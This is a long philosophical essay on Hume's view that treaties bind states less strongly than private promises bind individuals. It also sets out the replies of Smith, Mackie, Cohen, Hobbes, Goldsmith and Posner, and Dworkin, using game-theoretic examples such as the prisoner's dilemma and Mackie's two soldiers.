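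A defender of Hume could answer that the exception covers "particular emergencies", not the costs that both sides had in mind when they signed. Then the expense of the war would not release A, but a revolt at home that needed its whole army might. Hume does not draw this distinction himself, but the Vienna Convention draws a similar one, and its test is much stricter than considerable harm. With some exceptions, a state can end a treaty because circumstances have changed only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do.

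State A also decides for itself whether the harm is considerable, though Hume himself had argued that people need magistrates partly because the parties to a quarrel judge it badly.

### Practice as the measure

Hume thinks nobody can calculate how much weaker the duty between states is, and nobody has to, because people arrive at the proportion without study. They learn the degrees of duty better from the practice of the world than from "the most subtile philosophy". Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains that Hume then treats this practice as proof of his whole theory of justice. If the rules did not rest on convention and interest, people would not relax them where the interest is smaller.

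As an explanation, this reasoning is sound in form, though it looks circular because Hume seems to justify people's leniency by his theory and then support the theory by their leniency. The theory predicts that people will judge a breach less harshly where justice is less useful, and Hume observes that they do. A doctor reasons the same way when she infers an infection from a fever and then explains the fever by the infection. Hume's theory doesn't specify how much less harshly people will judge a breach, so he has to look elsewhere for that.

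Hume's argument becomes circular if somebody uses practice to justify a breach. If "practice" means what rulers do, each breach lowers the standard for judging the next, and rulers as a group could never behave worse than they should. The argument is easier to defend if Hume means the judgments people make about rulers, because people can condemn what rulers commonly do.

But one of Hume's own comparisons suggests that such judgments may have causes other than interest. In the next chapter of the *Treatise* he discusses chastity, which Mattey describes as a further test of the theory. Hume says that men's duty of chastity is weaker than women's in nearly the same proportion as the law of nations is weaker than the ordinary rules of justice. The *Enquiry* explains the stricter rule for women by the greater harm that a wife's infidelity does.

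Siitonen, in *Hume on the laws of nations and the relaxation of rulers' morality* (1997), uses this analogy to defend Hume. He argues that the principles of international law are the principles of justice between individuals, weakened by their wider application. He therefore considers Hume's claim about rulers far from refuted. He also expects the interest in peace and liberty, which Hume stressed, to help build an order of justice that does bind states, so he does not see the relaxation of rulers' morality as a reason to give up on international law.

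The analogy may weaken Hume's argument more than it supports it. Few readers today believe that the double standard about chastity reflected differences in usefulness. Men had most of the power to set the rule, and they set an easier one for themselves. Rulers and their ministers have similarly influenced how people talk about treaties, and they may have created some of the leniency that Hume observed.

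### Whether states still need one another less

For the remaining step, Hume argues that human beings cannot live at all outside society, while nations can manage without any dealings with each other and can even survive, "in some degree", under a general war. This was reasonable to believe in 1751. By then, Japan had restricted foreign trade to a few closely controlled channels for more than a century without endangering its survival.

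Even in Hume's time, the argument applied to some states more than others. Hume makes an exception for confederacies, such as the Achaean League of ancient Greece, the Swiss cantons and the United Provinces of the Netherlands. Their members needed the league so much that people regarded a breach of its terms as no less criminal than a private injury, and perhaps more so. For Hume, then, the strength of the duty depends on how much states need each other, not simply on their being states.

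Glossop, in *Hume and the Future of the Society of Nations*, argues in effect, though not in those terms, that this exception has become the rule. Hume lived before nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. States now also depend on each other far more than they did in the eighteenth century, both for resources and in how they handle their wastes. Because a nuclear war might end the human species, Glossop concludes that justice between nations is becoming as useful as justice between private persons and may be more useful.

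Glossop accepts Hume's principle that the strength of a duty is proportional to its usefulness and disputes only Hume's factual premises. If Glossop is right about the facts, a follower of Hume has to give up the conclusion that justice binds states less strongly, because that conclusion holds only as long as states need justice less than individuals do.

The objection works better for some treaties than for others. Nuclear weapons make it vital to keep the agreements that prevent a nuclear war, but they don't obviously make a treaty on herring quotas more important. States also seem able to cooperate on air traffic while distrusting each other about fishing, so a breach of one treaty does not necessarily damage trust in all of them. Hume's remarks on confederacies suggest a better answer, that the strength of the duty should vary with the agreement and with how much its parties need it.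 A small country that imports most of its food would then have a greater stake in trade agreements than a large one that could feed itself. This has the unattractive result that the most self-sufficient states, which are often the most powerful, have the least reason to keep their word.

### A larger shared interest and the temptation to cheat

Glossop's argument concerns how much states would lose if they stopped observing justice, which is a separate question from what one state can gain by cheating while the others comply.

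Two states that have agreed not to build a weapon face a prisoner's dilemma if each values joint restraint at 3, joint building at 1, being the only one with the weapon at 4, and being the only one without it at 0. Each state is better off by 2 when both refrain than when both build, but either can gain 1 more by cheating a partner who complies.

If the weapon becomes so destructive that building it is worth −100 to each state when both do so, their shared interest in restraint grows from 2 to 103. On Hume's principle, the moral obligation should also become much stronger, but the gain from cheating a partner who complies is still 1.

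The larger danger changes the best response for a state that discovers it has been cheated. It used to do better by building the weapon too, since 1 is more than 0, but now it does better by not building, since 0 is much more than −100. Game theorists call this situation chicken. A bold government might cheat because it believes its victim would not dare to respond, so a greater shared danger can make cheating safer for whoever moves first. Fear that the victim might respond anyway could still restrain that government. The temptation to cheat disappears only if building the weapon is dangerous even when the other state does not build. If being the only state with the weapon were worth 2, because the weapon might destroy its owner by accident, neither state would gain by building it.

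In Hume's account of government, individuals have the greatest possible interest in justice but still need magistrates to enforce it. If states have come to need each other as much as individuals do, they would presumably need something like magistrates too. Pavel (2021), in *Hume's Dynamic Coordination and International Law*, draws roughly that conclusion and argues for compulsory courts and stronger enforcement.

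Growing interdependence may not make states more peaceful. In *Smith and Hume at war*, Paganelli and Schumacher (2025) find that neither Hume nor his friend Adam Smith thought commerce necessarily brings peace, and that both thought it might lead to more wars. Smith blamed such wars on merchants and manufacturers seeking monopolies, while Hume blamed them on human nature.

### Adam Smith's explanation

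Smith saw the same leniency towards rulers as Hume did but judged it differently. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, he holds that people should judge their conduct as an impartial spectator would, meaning someone who knows the facts and has no stake in them. When two nations are hostile, the only impartial spectators are neutral countries, which are too far away for their opinions to be noticed. Citizens want the approval of their fellow citizens, and they can best get it by enraging the enemy. So a ruler who profits by breaking a treaty suffers "scarce any dishonour", and people admire an ambassador who dupes a foreign minister and regard a man who refuses to cheat as a fool.

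Smith sees this leniency as an example of how moral feelings become corrupted. Hume thinks people are lenient because the duty really is weaker, while Smith thinks they are heeding the wrong people's opinions. To decide between them, one would have to ask well-informed people from neutral countries to judge a broken treaty. If Hume is right, they should still be more lenient than they would be about a private fraud, but if Smith is right, they should come much closer to condemning both alike. Hume's confederacies do not settle the matter, because the members of a league both need each other more and live closer to the people who judge them.

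Smith's account of the motives of rulers is bleaker than Hume's. Smith writes later in the book that neighbouring states have no common superior and live in constant fear of each other, and that each sovereign gives his neighbours as little justice as he expects from them. He calls much of what states profess about the laws of nations "mere pretence and profession". Hume's mechanism works in reverse here, because everyone expects the worst and acts accordingly.

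Smith still thought a breach was serious. In *Of the Laws of Nations*, part of his Glasgow lectures from the 1760s, he says that almost anything that would justify a lawsuit between individuals can justify a war between states, including refusal to pay a debt, if the injured state has first demanded satisfaction. He also expects the rules to be uncertain and irregular where there is no legislator or judge. Van de Haar concludes in *Adam Smith, Hugo Grotius, and International Law* that Smith saw very little binding force in international law, but thought sovereigns had a duty to follow it and that it was a useful moral yardstick even when they did not.

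In the lectures, Smith also gives a reason why states break their word that does not depend on how much they need each other. In the part titled *Of Police*, a word that then covered trade and public regulation, he observes that a merchant may make twenty contracts in a day, so he would lose more by even appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating one customer. Nations negotiate only "twice or thrice in a century", so one successful fraud can be worth more to them than a good name. Smith says that France had had a bad name in Britain since the reign of Louis XIV and that this had done France no harm. He argues that states would be as careful as merchants if they had to negotiate once or twice a day.

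Hume's penalty of lost trust depends on states expecting to deal with each other again soon. Two states may desperately need a peace treaty but have little to fear from a bad reputation if they will not negotiate again for thirty years. States that deal with each other constantly may keep their word even on matters that neither much needs.

Governments today negotiate far more often than Smith supposed, and tens of thousands of treaties are in force. His reasoning suggests that governments should therefore be more careful of their reputations than the rulers he knew. Concern for reputation helps most in routine business such as trade and aviation, where a cheat soon has to face the same partners again. Rivals conclude major arms treaties perhaps once a decade, and a government can gain a great deal by breaching one, so on arms control governments are still in much the position Smith described.

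## What Mackie and Marshall Cohen made of Hume's view

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who taught at Oxford, agreed with Hume that people invent the rules of morality, and tried to explain what they are for. Marshall Cohen, an American philosopher, thought Hume had confused the rules people happen to accept with just rules. The difference matters for treaties because a treaty can benefit everyone who signed it and still be unfair.

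### Morality as a device

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie denies that there are objective values, meaning values that would hold whatever anybody wanted or felt. He argues that they would be unlike anything else in the universe and that nobody could explain how people come to know about them. Someone who says that torture is wrong usually means that it is objectively wrong, which Mackie considers a mistake. An essay on the book in The New York Review of Books explains that Mackie calls his view an "error theory" because he thinks the false belief is part of what moral words mean.

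Mackie still thought that people could not do without morality. Like Hume, he started from limited sympathy and scarce goods, and he saw morality as a device for counteracting the harm they lead to. As the essay describes his view, philosophers therefore have the practical task of constructing principles of constraint that would counteract this harm and that people with ordinary human motives could follow.

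One can ask whether a device works and whether a better one is possible. A treaty is a bad device if no government has a motive to keep it, however excellent it would be if everyone did. A treaty is also a bad device if every government keeps it but the harm continues as before, as with the whaling quotas that matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway.

### Two soldiers at their posts

Mackie illustrates the need for such a device with two soldiers. In *The Moral Game* (2011), a blog post that retells the example, they are guarding separate posts when they hear the enemy coming, and each must decide whether to stay or run. If both stay, they have a good chance of surviving. If both run, the enemy overruns the position and may capture or kill them. If only one runs, he will probably escape while the other holds off the enemy and probably dies.

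Suppose that the first two rows of this table give a soldier's chances of survival in per cent:

| | The other stays | The other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 80 | 20 |
| Run | 90 | 50 |
| Run, if running also carries a cost of 20 | 70 | 30 |

Each soldier improves his own chance of surviving by running, whatever the other does. He gains 10 percentage points if the other stays and 30 if the other runs too. Both therefore run, and each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving instead of the 80 per cent he would have had if both had stayed.

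Both men would be safer if they were chained to their posts, because each would then have the 80 per cent chance. Each should therefore welcome his chain as long as the other man wore one too. Armies mostly rely on discipline and honour instead. They punish soldiers who run, and they teach soldiers to be ashamed of abandoning a comrade.

The last row of the table shows the effect of punishment and shame if a soldier minds them as much as losing 20 points of his chance of survival. He now does better to stay if his comrade stays (80 against 70), but still does better to run if his comrade runs (30 against 20). The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. With a penalty below 10 it would have remained a dilemma, and with a penalty above 30 he would stay whatever the other did. A moderate sense of honour is therefore enough to keep both soldiers at their posts only if each believes that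 the other has it too, and a soldier who stays because he wrongly expects his comrade to stay will probably die.

A state comes closest to making itself unable to break a treaty when it gives up the means of doing so, for example by destroying its missiles and the factories that made them. It can usually rebuild them, but that takes time, which the other side can use if it notices.

Sanctions correspond to military discipline, except that states have no officer above them. The other soldiers have to punish a deserter themselves, and each may prefer to leave it to someone else.

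Good faith corresponds to a soldier's honour, but honour is less dependable between governments. A soldier's comrades despise him for running, but when a government breaks a treaty, its own citizens may think no worse of it, as Adam Smith observed of rulers. Its officials may even feel that honour requires them to put their country first.

Inspection is like a window between the two posts, which lets each soldier see the other but does not hold either in place. If each can see the other leave in time to run too, the first to run has no one holding off the enemy behind him. His chance of survival falls from 90 percent towards 50, so he does better to stay even if he has no honour and fears no punishment. But the window does not help a soldier who first sees the empty post when the enemy is already upon him.

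Hume's farmers had to think of next year's harvest, but a soldier whose comrade deserts him will probably not live to retaliate. Fear of losing a partner's trust therefore does little to deter a deserter or a state planning a breakout. Honour can still deter desertion, because a man can be ashamed of running even if no one survives to reproach him.

Mackie's soldiers face a common enemy, so the example fits two allies under attack or two countries trying to contain an epidemic better than it fits the parties to an arms treaty, who are often enemies. Armies also spend years teaching recruits to be loyal to the men beside them, while no institution teaches American and Russian generals to be loyal to each other.

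### Why Cohen called Hume a sceptic

Cohen made his case in *Moral skepticism and international relations* (1984), which Alexander and Beitz (1986) reprinted as the whole first part of their reader *International Ethics*. He returned to the subject in a lecture at the Salzburg Seminar in June 1986, which appeared in Spanish as *Escepticismo moral en las relaciones internacionales*.

The lecture describes several kinds of sceptic. Political realists such as Hans Morgenthau and the American diplomat George Kennan hold that statesmen should pursue the national interest, and that political rather than moral standards apply to their conduct. Followers of Hobbes hold that moral judgements have no application where there is no sovereign. Other writers say that states have a special morality. Cohen finds that this "morality" is often just a description of how some nations behave, which leaves open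 whether that behaviour is acceptable.

Hume's view is the mildest on the list. Cohen calls it a moderate scepticism because it applies ordinary morality to princes, but with less force. He considers it the most influential and sophisticated view of its type that he knows, and adds that the British historian E. H. Carr held a similar view.

"Sceptic" is a doubtful label for Hume. *Skepticizam i međunarodni odnosi*, an article that defends scepticism and realism against Cohen and others, takes the sceptic to claim that there are no objective moral principles for judging international conduct. Hume does trace morality to human feeling, but he judges princes by the same rules as everybody else. Abranches, in *Can Hypocrisy Be a Virtue?*, contrasts him with Niccolò Machiavelli, who treated politics and morality as separate. Machiavelli judges a prince's deceit only by whether it works, while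 Hume still blames the prince, though less than he would blame a private person.

Mackie fits the definition of a sceptic better than Hume does. But Mackie's scepticism covers all moral judgements, including those about theft and murder at home, so it doesn't exempt states from morality any more than it exempts individuals.

Abranches also suggests that if usefulness is the measure of virtue, a prince may sometimes have a moral duty to be a hypocrite because hypocrisy is useful to the state. This would make Hume a much stronger sceptic than Cohen took him for, but it does not follow from what Hume wrote. Hume weakens the duty to keep promises but does not remove it. He also measures virtue by usefulness to people in general, and a fraud that enriches one country by robbing another may not be useful to them.

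### Cohen's case against the stronger sceptics

Cohen thinks realists rely on too simple an idea of morality. They notice that some acts of statecraft seem acceptable although they break moral rules, and conclude that statesmen must answer to a different standard. He cites the historian Mowat, who equated morality with the Ten Commandments and allowed no exceptions to them. But moral rules have exceptions in private life too. A person may lie to the Gestapo to save a Jew hiding in the attic, or break a minor promise to help someone badly hurt in an accident. Ordinary morality may also permit a statesman to lie to save a country from an unjust attack, in which case he needs no special political standard to excuse him.

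Moral considerations can also conflict, as in Cohen's example of a treaty. When Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in 1935, Britain and France failed to meet their treaty obligation to impose sanctions, agreeing to some but leaving out oil. Realists say that the two governments put national interest above a moral duty. Cohen leaves open whether the failure was justified, but suggests a better defence. Britain and France could argue that another moral reason outweighed their obligation, because they saw that they would soon be at war with fascism and that sanctions would weaken them for it.

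This gives Cohen a different explanation of why people excuse rulers more readily. Hume thought the duty to keep a treaty weighs less than the duty to keep a private promise. On Cohen's approach the duty could weigh just as much, but rulers more often have a strong reason to break it, such as thousands of lives at stake. The two explanations differ when a ruler has only a slight reason for the breach. If a government breaks a trade agreement to win a few votes, Hume's remark about "a more trivial motive" allows for an excuse, but Cohen's approach does not.

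A drawback of Cohen's approach is that governments can present almost any interest as a weighty moral reason. He insists that many acts realists defend are still wrong, including Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914. A treaty bound Germany to respect Belgium's neutrality, but the German chancellor pleaded necessity. Cohen is surely right about Belgium, but the lecture offers no general test for telling a real necessity from a pretended one.

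Some realists argue that a statesman is a trustee for his people and must therefore put their interests first. Cohen replies that the head of a company has no duty to sell thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, even if selling it would make the most money for the other shareholders. Acting for others does not entitle a person to do what would be wrong if he did it for himself.

Cohen also thinks the realists are wrong about how states behave. Morgenthau himself admitted that disaster relief and scientific exchanges need not be struggles for power. For several years after 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union. Cohen takes this as a sign that moral considerations restrained it to some extent. They may have, but the evidence is weak, because the United States had few bombs at first and a public tired of war.

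Cohen argues, against the followers of Hobbes, that some moral rules would hold even without a sovereign. Self-defence could justify much of the violence in such a condition, but not attacks on children or the sick, who threaten nobody. A state also does not automatically have a person's right of self-defence, because it can cease to exist without anyone dying. Some American colonies and German principalities gave up their sovereignty because they expected to be safer as part of a larger state.

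States are also less vulnerable than the individuals Hobbes had in mind. Cohen borrows the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's observation that states do not sleep, grow old or fall ill, and Hobbes's own point that a country can stay productive even during a war. Many countries are also friendly and do not fear each other. A government therefore has less excuse than a frightened individual for treating every breach as a matter of survival.

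Hume starts from nearly the same fact as Cohen but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that because states can survive a general war, they need the rules less, which weakens their duty to follow them. Cohen thinks this ability makes it safer for states to keep the rules, which removes an excuse for breaking them. The two inferences are compatible, since a rule can be both less useful to a party and less dangerous for it to follow. But Hume considered only how much states need justice, and left out how little a secure state risks by keeping its word.

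Some people who accept all this say that nuclear weapons have put states back in Hobbes's condition, where every state must arm itself as well as it can. Cohen replies that states can still distinguish weapons that threaten a rival from weapons that do not. A first-strike weapon can destroy the other side's forces before they are used, while a second-strike weapon can survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides have only second-strike weapons, neither gains by attacking first. Cohen concludes that governments have a strong moral obligation to try to establish this arrangement, and that moral duties in international affairs are perhaps more urgent than ever.

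A follower of Hume can accept this conclusion for Hume's own reasons. *Hume and the Future of the Society of Nations* does so, arguing that nuclear weapons have made justice between states more useful. Neither argument shows that governments will do what has become so urgent, since a soldier at his post runs even though he too has an urgent interest in both men staying.

### Accepted conventions and just ones

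Cohen criticises Hume in only one paragraph of the lecture. He mainly objects that Hume tends to identify accepted conventions with what justice requires, whereas people need to be able to criticise conventions as unjust. Between 1772 and 1795, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves by a series of treaties. All three gained, and each had reason to respect the others' shares. If accepted conventions settled what was just, it would be hard to say what was wrong with this one.

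Hume has part of an answer. Sayre-McCord explains that Hume distinguishes what people approve of from what they would approve of from a "general point of view", setting aside their own interests. Only approval from that point of view shows that a trait is a virtue. Prussians who profited from the partition might praise their king for it, but to judge him from the general point of view, they would have to set aside their profits and consider the Poles.

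Hume thought that people are capable of this. In a passage that Abranches quotes, Hume remarks that Machiavelli treats poisoning and perjury as lawful arts of power when he writes as a politician, but is indignant about vice when he writes as a historian. The historian has nothing to gain from the crimes he describes.

The answer is only partial, because Hume also held that we owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to creatures too weak to resist us. Someone taking the general point of view could therefore condemn the partition as cruel, but if the Poles were too weak to resist, it is not clear that Hume could call it unjust.

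Cohen also argues that an agreement may be unjust even if both parties gain from it, because one may gain much more than the other. Suppose two states, A and B, share a river and each earns 10 a year from it while they quarrel. Under a treaty, A would earn 90 and B would earn 12. Both would be better off and have a reason to comply. But A would gain 80 and B only 2, while a different division of the water might have let each gain 41.

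An unequal gain can be fair. If A had built all the dams, it might deserve most of the benefit. The objection is stronger when one side has caused the situation that the treaty relieves. A peace treaty leaves a defeated country better off than further bombardment would, but that is a poor reason to call its terms just. The promise to a robber, which Hume thought did not bind, is similar, since the man who makes it prefers paying to dying. The modern law of treaties also voids a treaty that a state obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force.

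A Humean can also object that lopsided treaties may not last. State B loses only 2 if the river treaty collapses, so its natural obligation to keep it is slight, and a small domestic quarrel might be enough to make it leave. If A wants the treaty to last, it should offer better terms. This is good advice, but it does least for the states that most need better terms. If B were so poor that it could not do without the extra 2, it would stay, and A would have no reason to offer more.

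Cohen's remaining objection is that conventions may be missing where they are most needed, especially between states. He says the probable reason is a lack of mutual interest, and then cites the prisoner's dilemma, which is a separate problem. If a factory upstream poisons a river, the upstream state may gain nothing from a rule against pollution, so the two states share no interest in having one. In an arms race, both sides might gain from a limit and still fail to agree on it.

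Mackie's view of morality helps with arms races. The soldiers are in exactly the situation Cohen describes, and Mackie treats it as the reason people need moral constraints. A missing convention is then a fault that people can try to repair, so they need not accept the existing rules as final. The polluted river is harder for Hume and Mackie. The downstream state can offer to pay for cleaner water, which would give both sides an interest in a rule. Otherwise it has to appeal to its neighbours' humanity, because Hume's account of justice gives it no stronger claim.

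### A standard that does not depend on conventions

Cohen wants people to judge conventions by a conception of justice, but he does not supply one in the lecture, and he admits that he has no philosophically satisfactory account of morality. He appeals to the rights of nations and persons, and cites the United Nations Charter and declarations of human rights as signs of how widely people recognise these rights. But states adopted those documents by agreement, so if the documents are the standard, Cohen is judging conventions by another convention. If they are only evidence of the standard, he still has to say what it is.

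In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls had proposed that just principles for states are those their representatives would choose if none of them knew which state he represented, or how rich or powerful it was. The principles can be just even if no actual government has accepted them. In the river example, a representative who might represent B would have good reason to reject gains of 80 and 2 when each state could have had 41.

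This shows what a fair treaty might look like, but not why A would sign one. Mackie discusses the general form of this problem in *Hume's Moral Theory* (1980). Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher a generation before Hume, believed that moral truths are as necessary as those of mathematics, and that any intelligent being who understands them will act on them unless self-interest or passion gets in the way. Hume objected that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Mackie thinks Hume overstated his case, but also that Clarke and his followers completely failed to produce the proofs they promised.

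Mackie considers one way that believers in objective moral truths could answer Hume's argument. They could say that a person might fully see that something is right and still have no wish to do it. Mackie calls this a big concession, because Clarke and many others held that moral truths make demands on people whatever they want.

Defenders of Cohen have the same choice. They can agree with Clarke that any government that understood justice would have a reason to be just, but then they have to explain where that reason comes from. Or they can say that a government may understand justice and ignore it, in which case the standard could still be correct but would not explain why states keep treaties.

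Mackie also gives Cohen a possible reply when he points out that Clarke's belief in necessary moral truths could motivate Clarke even if it was false. In the same way, voters and officials who believe that their country owes others fair treatment may act on that belief, whether or not an objective standard exists. Cohen observes that a democratic people may want its government to act on moral grounds, and that critics of American policy can point to principles in the country's own public law. Cohen can therefore show that ideas of justice influence states without refuting Mackie, but he needs evidence that enough people hold these ideas and act on them, and the lecture contains only a little.

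Such beliefs affect governments much as honour affects soldiers, but they can conflict. Two soldiers at a guard post both know what it means to stay, while two governments may each sincerely believe that justice entitles them to the larger share of a river. The more sincerely they believe it, the harder they will find it to compromise. Under a treaty with definite quotas, both know what to do even if neither thinks the quotas ideal. Hume's argument is stronger here, because people who disagree about justice still need rules that they can all recognise.

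Hume, Mackie and Cohen agree that parties who reason well about their own interests can end up with a result that none of them wants, and that moral beliefs can change what people do. They could support some of the same policies for different reasons. Hume could favour Cohen's proposal to keep only second-strike weapons because both sides have an interest in surviving. On Mackie's approach, the proposal would be a good device if governments had the motives to keep to it. Cohen thinks governments owe it to each other to try to bring it about.

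## The claim that only interest and force bind states

Hume, Mackie and Cohen all allowed that moral beliefs can help hold a government to its treaties. Other writers think that only the state's own interest and the power of others to hurt it do so. People usually trace this view to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars.

### Hobbes on agreements without a sword

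Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them cannot rely on their agreements. When two people exchange promises, one usually has to go first, and he cannot be sure that the other will do his part. Words are too weak to hold back ambition and greed unless people also fear punishment, so Hobbes concluded that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy was a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks an agreement, which makes it safe to go first.

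Hume's two farmers have the same problem, and Hobbes had already noticed part of Hume's solution. He imagines a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit, even after the other side has performed. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive alone in such dangerous conditions, and that no group will knowingly keep a member who cheats his helpers. The fool can stay only if the others fail to notice that he cheats, and he would be unwise to count on that. So without a sovereign, whoever performs second still has a good reason to do so, but whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will.

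Governments can sometimes arrange a treaty so that no state has to act far ahead of the others. If two states each have to destroy 100 missiles, they can do it ten at a time, and neither will ever be more than ten missiles ahead of the other. But each still needs a way to know that the other has destroyed its ten.

"Hobbesian" has come to describe a world in which states cannot trust each other at all. Mayerfeld (2023), reviewing Pavel's book *Law Beyond the State*, says Hobbes believed that states cannot cooperate without an international sovereign. The legal scholar David Singh Grewal has argued that Hobbes's view of relations between states was less bleak than the label suggests, and several passages in *Leviathan* support him.

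Hobbes says that kings are always in the posture of gladiators, with their weapons pointed at each other and spies in each other's countries. But he adds that kings protect their subjects' work this way and so spare them the misery of people who have no government. Cohen later used this point against Hobbes's followers. Hobbes calls leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". He also holds that a weak king who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless he has some new and just cause for fear. This rule is stricter than the modern law of treaties.

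Hobbes never proposed a sovereign to rule over states. His claim about their agreements is weaker than the one people attribute to him, and harder to refute. He argued that states can make useful agreements but cannot rely on them for long, because each state judges for itself whether it has a new cause for fear.

### Law as a product of interest

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner give the best-known modern version of the argument in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They hold that international law is simply a product of states pursuing their interests and does not pull states to comply against those interests. In a later book, which Pavel quotes, Posner writes that international law "is not a check on state self-interest".

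In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), Goldsmith and Posner complain that critics have misread them as thinking international law is useless. In their account, states gain from cooperating, and "international law" is the name for the resulting equilibria, patterns of conduct that no state would gain by abandoning on its own. The wording of a treaty matters a good deal because it affects whether states manage to cooperate and on what terms. A rule can last a long time, but states renegotiate or break it when their power or preferences change.

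So far this is close to Hume, who also thought that states keep treaties because they gain from the practice. But Hume went on to explain how people come to approve of keeping agreements for its own sake, while Goldsmith and Posner deliberately left any such motive out of their model. They did not deny that leaders and citizens may want to comply with international law, but they thought that citing this preference would not help explain why states keep some rules and break others.

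Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, accepts the assumption that states are rational and selfish but complains that Goldsmith and Posner's *The Limits of International Law* sometimes presents it as a finding. Goldsmith and Posner say they have argued that the best explanation of compliance is "simply that states act out of self-interest". But a model that assumes states are selfish cannot show that they have no other motives.

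Historians can look for this motive in what officials wrote when they made their decisions. Guzman cites the legal scholar David Golove, who did this for disputes between Britain and the United States over the rights of neutral ships during the American Civil War. Goldsmith and Posner had used these disputes as evidence for their theory. Golove accused them of inferring motives from events while ignoring a great deal of direct evidence, and found that customary law (the unwritten rules that states treat as binding) had played a "surprisingly robust role". If Golove is right, the law had some influence of its own in that case, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

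Goldsmith and Posner also argue that cooperation between two states is more stable than cooperation among many. They think apparent cooperation among many states is mostly a mixture of coordination and deals between pairs. Hume made nearly the same point when he argued that two neighbours can manage to drain a meadow together but a thousand cannot.

International trade is Guzman's counterexample. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally offer every other member the lowest tariff they offer any member, so a concession to one benefits them all. Suppose that under a proposed deal, state A would lose 1 in its dealings with state B but gain 3 with state C. If trade bargains were sets of separate deals between pairs of states, A would refuse the terms with B. Guzman observes that states instead accept poor terms with one partner because they gain more from another.

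This shows that many states can bargain together, but Goldsmith and Posner have a partial answer. When a WTO member breaks the rules, only a state injured by the breach may retaliate, so members still enforce the bargain in pairs.

Another objection is that a theory based on self-interest can explain too much. The folk theorems of game theory show, roughly, that if players expect to deal with each other for long enough, almost any pattern of cooperation can be an equilibrium. A reply to Posner on the blog Crooked Timber (2009) concludes that there is then a game-theoretic rationale "for practically anything", including respect for human rights and obedience to inconvenient rulings. So the claim that states follow their interests predicts very little by itself. Goldsmith and Posner's more specific claim, that agreements between two parties are sturdier than agreements among many, can be tested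 against the record of treaties.

### Whether breaking a treaty is wrong

Goldsmith and Posner also say that states have no moral obligation to comply with international law when it goes against their interests. Posner had already argued this in a 2003 *Stanford Law Review* article, "Do States Have a Moral Obligation to Obey International Law?"

His example is the kidnapping of Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust. In May 1960 Israeli agents seized him near Buenos Aires and secretly flew him to Israel. Argentina complained that Israel had violated its sovereignty, and the United Nations Security Council asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation". That August the two governments declared the incident closed. Israel kept Eichmann, tried him and hanged him in 1962.

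The claim that Israel should have obeyed the law might be prudential or moral. The prudential claim is that the breach was a mistake because it might do Israel more harm than good, for example by angering Argentina or encouraging other governments to kidnap people. The moral claim is that Israel did wrong by breaking the law, even if the breach did Israel no harm. Posner accepts that states often have prudential reasons to obey international law, but denies that they have a moral duty to do so.

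The example suits his case because many people think Israel was right to bring Eichmann to trial. But this does not show that the law had no moral weight. As Cohen might have said, someone could think that Israel had a duty to respect Argentina's sovereignty but that the need to try a mass murderer outweighed it. It would then make sense that Israel owed Argentina an apology.

Posner also asks who would bear the duty, the state or its citizens. A state has no conscience and no life of its own, so the usual reasons for holding a person to a promise, such as respect for that person's free choice, do not obviously apply to it. Any penalty for its breach also falls on people. But if the citizens bear the duty, it is hard to say how they acquired it. Most of them never promised anything, some voted against the government that did, and others may have lived under a dictator.

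The difficulty grows with time. If a government signs a treaty in 1950, nearly everyone who could have voted for it will be dead by 2050. Companies also keep their debts when their owners change, but shareholders choose to buy in and pay less if the company owes a lot, while people don't choose the country they are born in and aren't compensated for its debts.

Hume can answer much of this because he does not base the duty to keep promises on free choice. He thinks promises bind because people need the practice of promising, and later citizens need their state to be able to make lasting promises. If each government could bind only itself, no state could borrow for thirty years or settle a border permanently, and its neighbours would have to renegotiate every peace after every election. People who inherit the burdens of old treaties also inherit their state's ability to make lasting promises.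 This answer is strongest for treaties that are useful overall, and weak for people whose dictator sold their river water for a century.

### Dworkin's appeal to legitimacy

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in a 2013 article published after his death, also denied that consent could be the basis of international law. *A Reply to Dworkin’s New Theory of International Law* (Chilton, 2013) sets out Dworkin's reasons, one of which is close to Posner's. Dworkin thought it unfair to hold people to what earlier generations had agreed to. He also pointed out that states must obey some rules, such as the ban on slavery, whether or not they consent, and that the rule that consent creates obligations cannot itself rest on consent.

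Posner concluded that states have no duty to obey international law, but Dworkin found another source for the duty in what a government owes its own people. He argued that because a government forces people to obey it, it must be legitimate, meaning it must have a right to rule them. Unlimited sovereignty makes every government less legitimate because it leaves citizens without protection if their own state abuses them, discourages other states from helping them, and prevents governments from cooperating against shared dangers such as overfishing and climate change. Each government therefore has a duty to reduce these failings, which it can do by accepting international law.

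Dworkin proposed a principle of "salience" to determine which rules a state must accept. If a significant number of states with a significant population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have a prima facie duty to join them, meaning one that stronger reasons can override. The duty holds only if wider acceptance would make the joining state and the international order more legitimate. For example, if 120 states had agreed to limit fishing in the open ocean, a state that had never signed might still have a duty to observe the limits. On this view, it does not matter that today's citizens never promised anything, because their government owes the duty to them.

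Chilton mainly objects that the theory works better for dictatorships than for democracies. Dworkin thought that a legitimate government must give its citizens a say. Suppose that most voters reject a climate agreement because they think future generations will be richer and better able to pay. If the government may follow its voters, the duty binds only those who agree with it, which comes close to the consent theory that Dworkin rejected. If the government must comply anyway, legitimacy requires it to override its own citizens.

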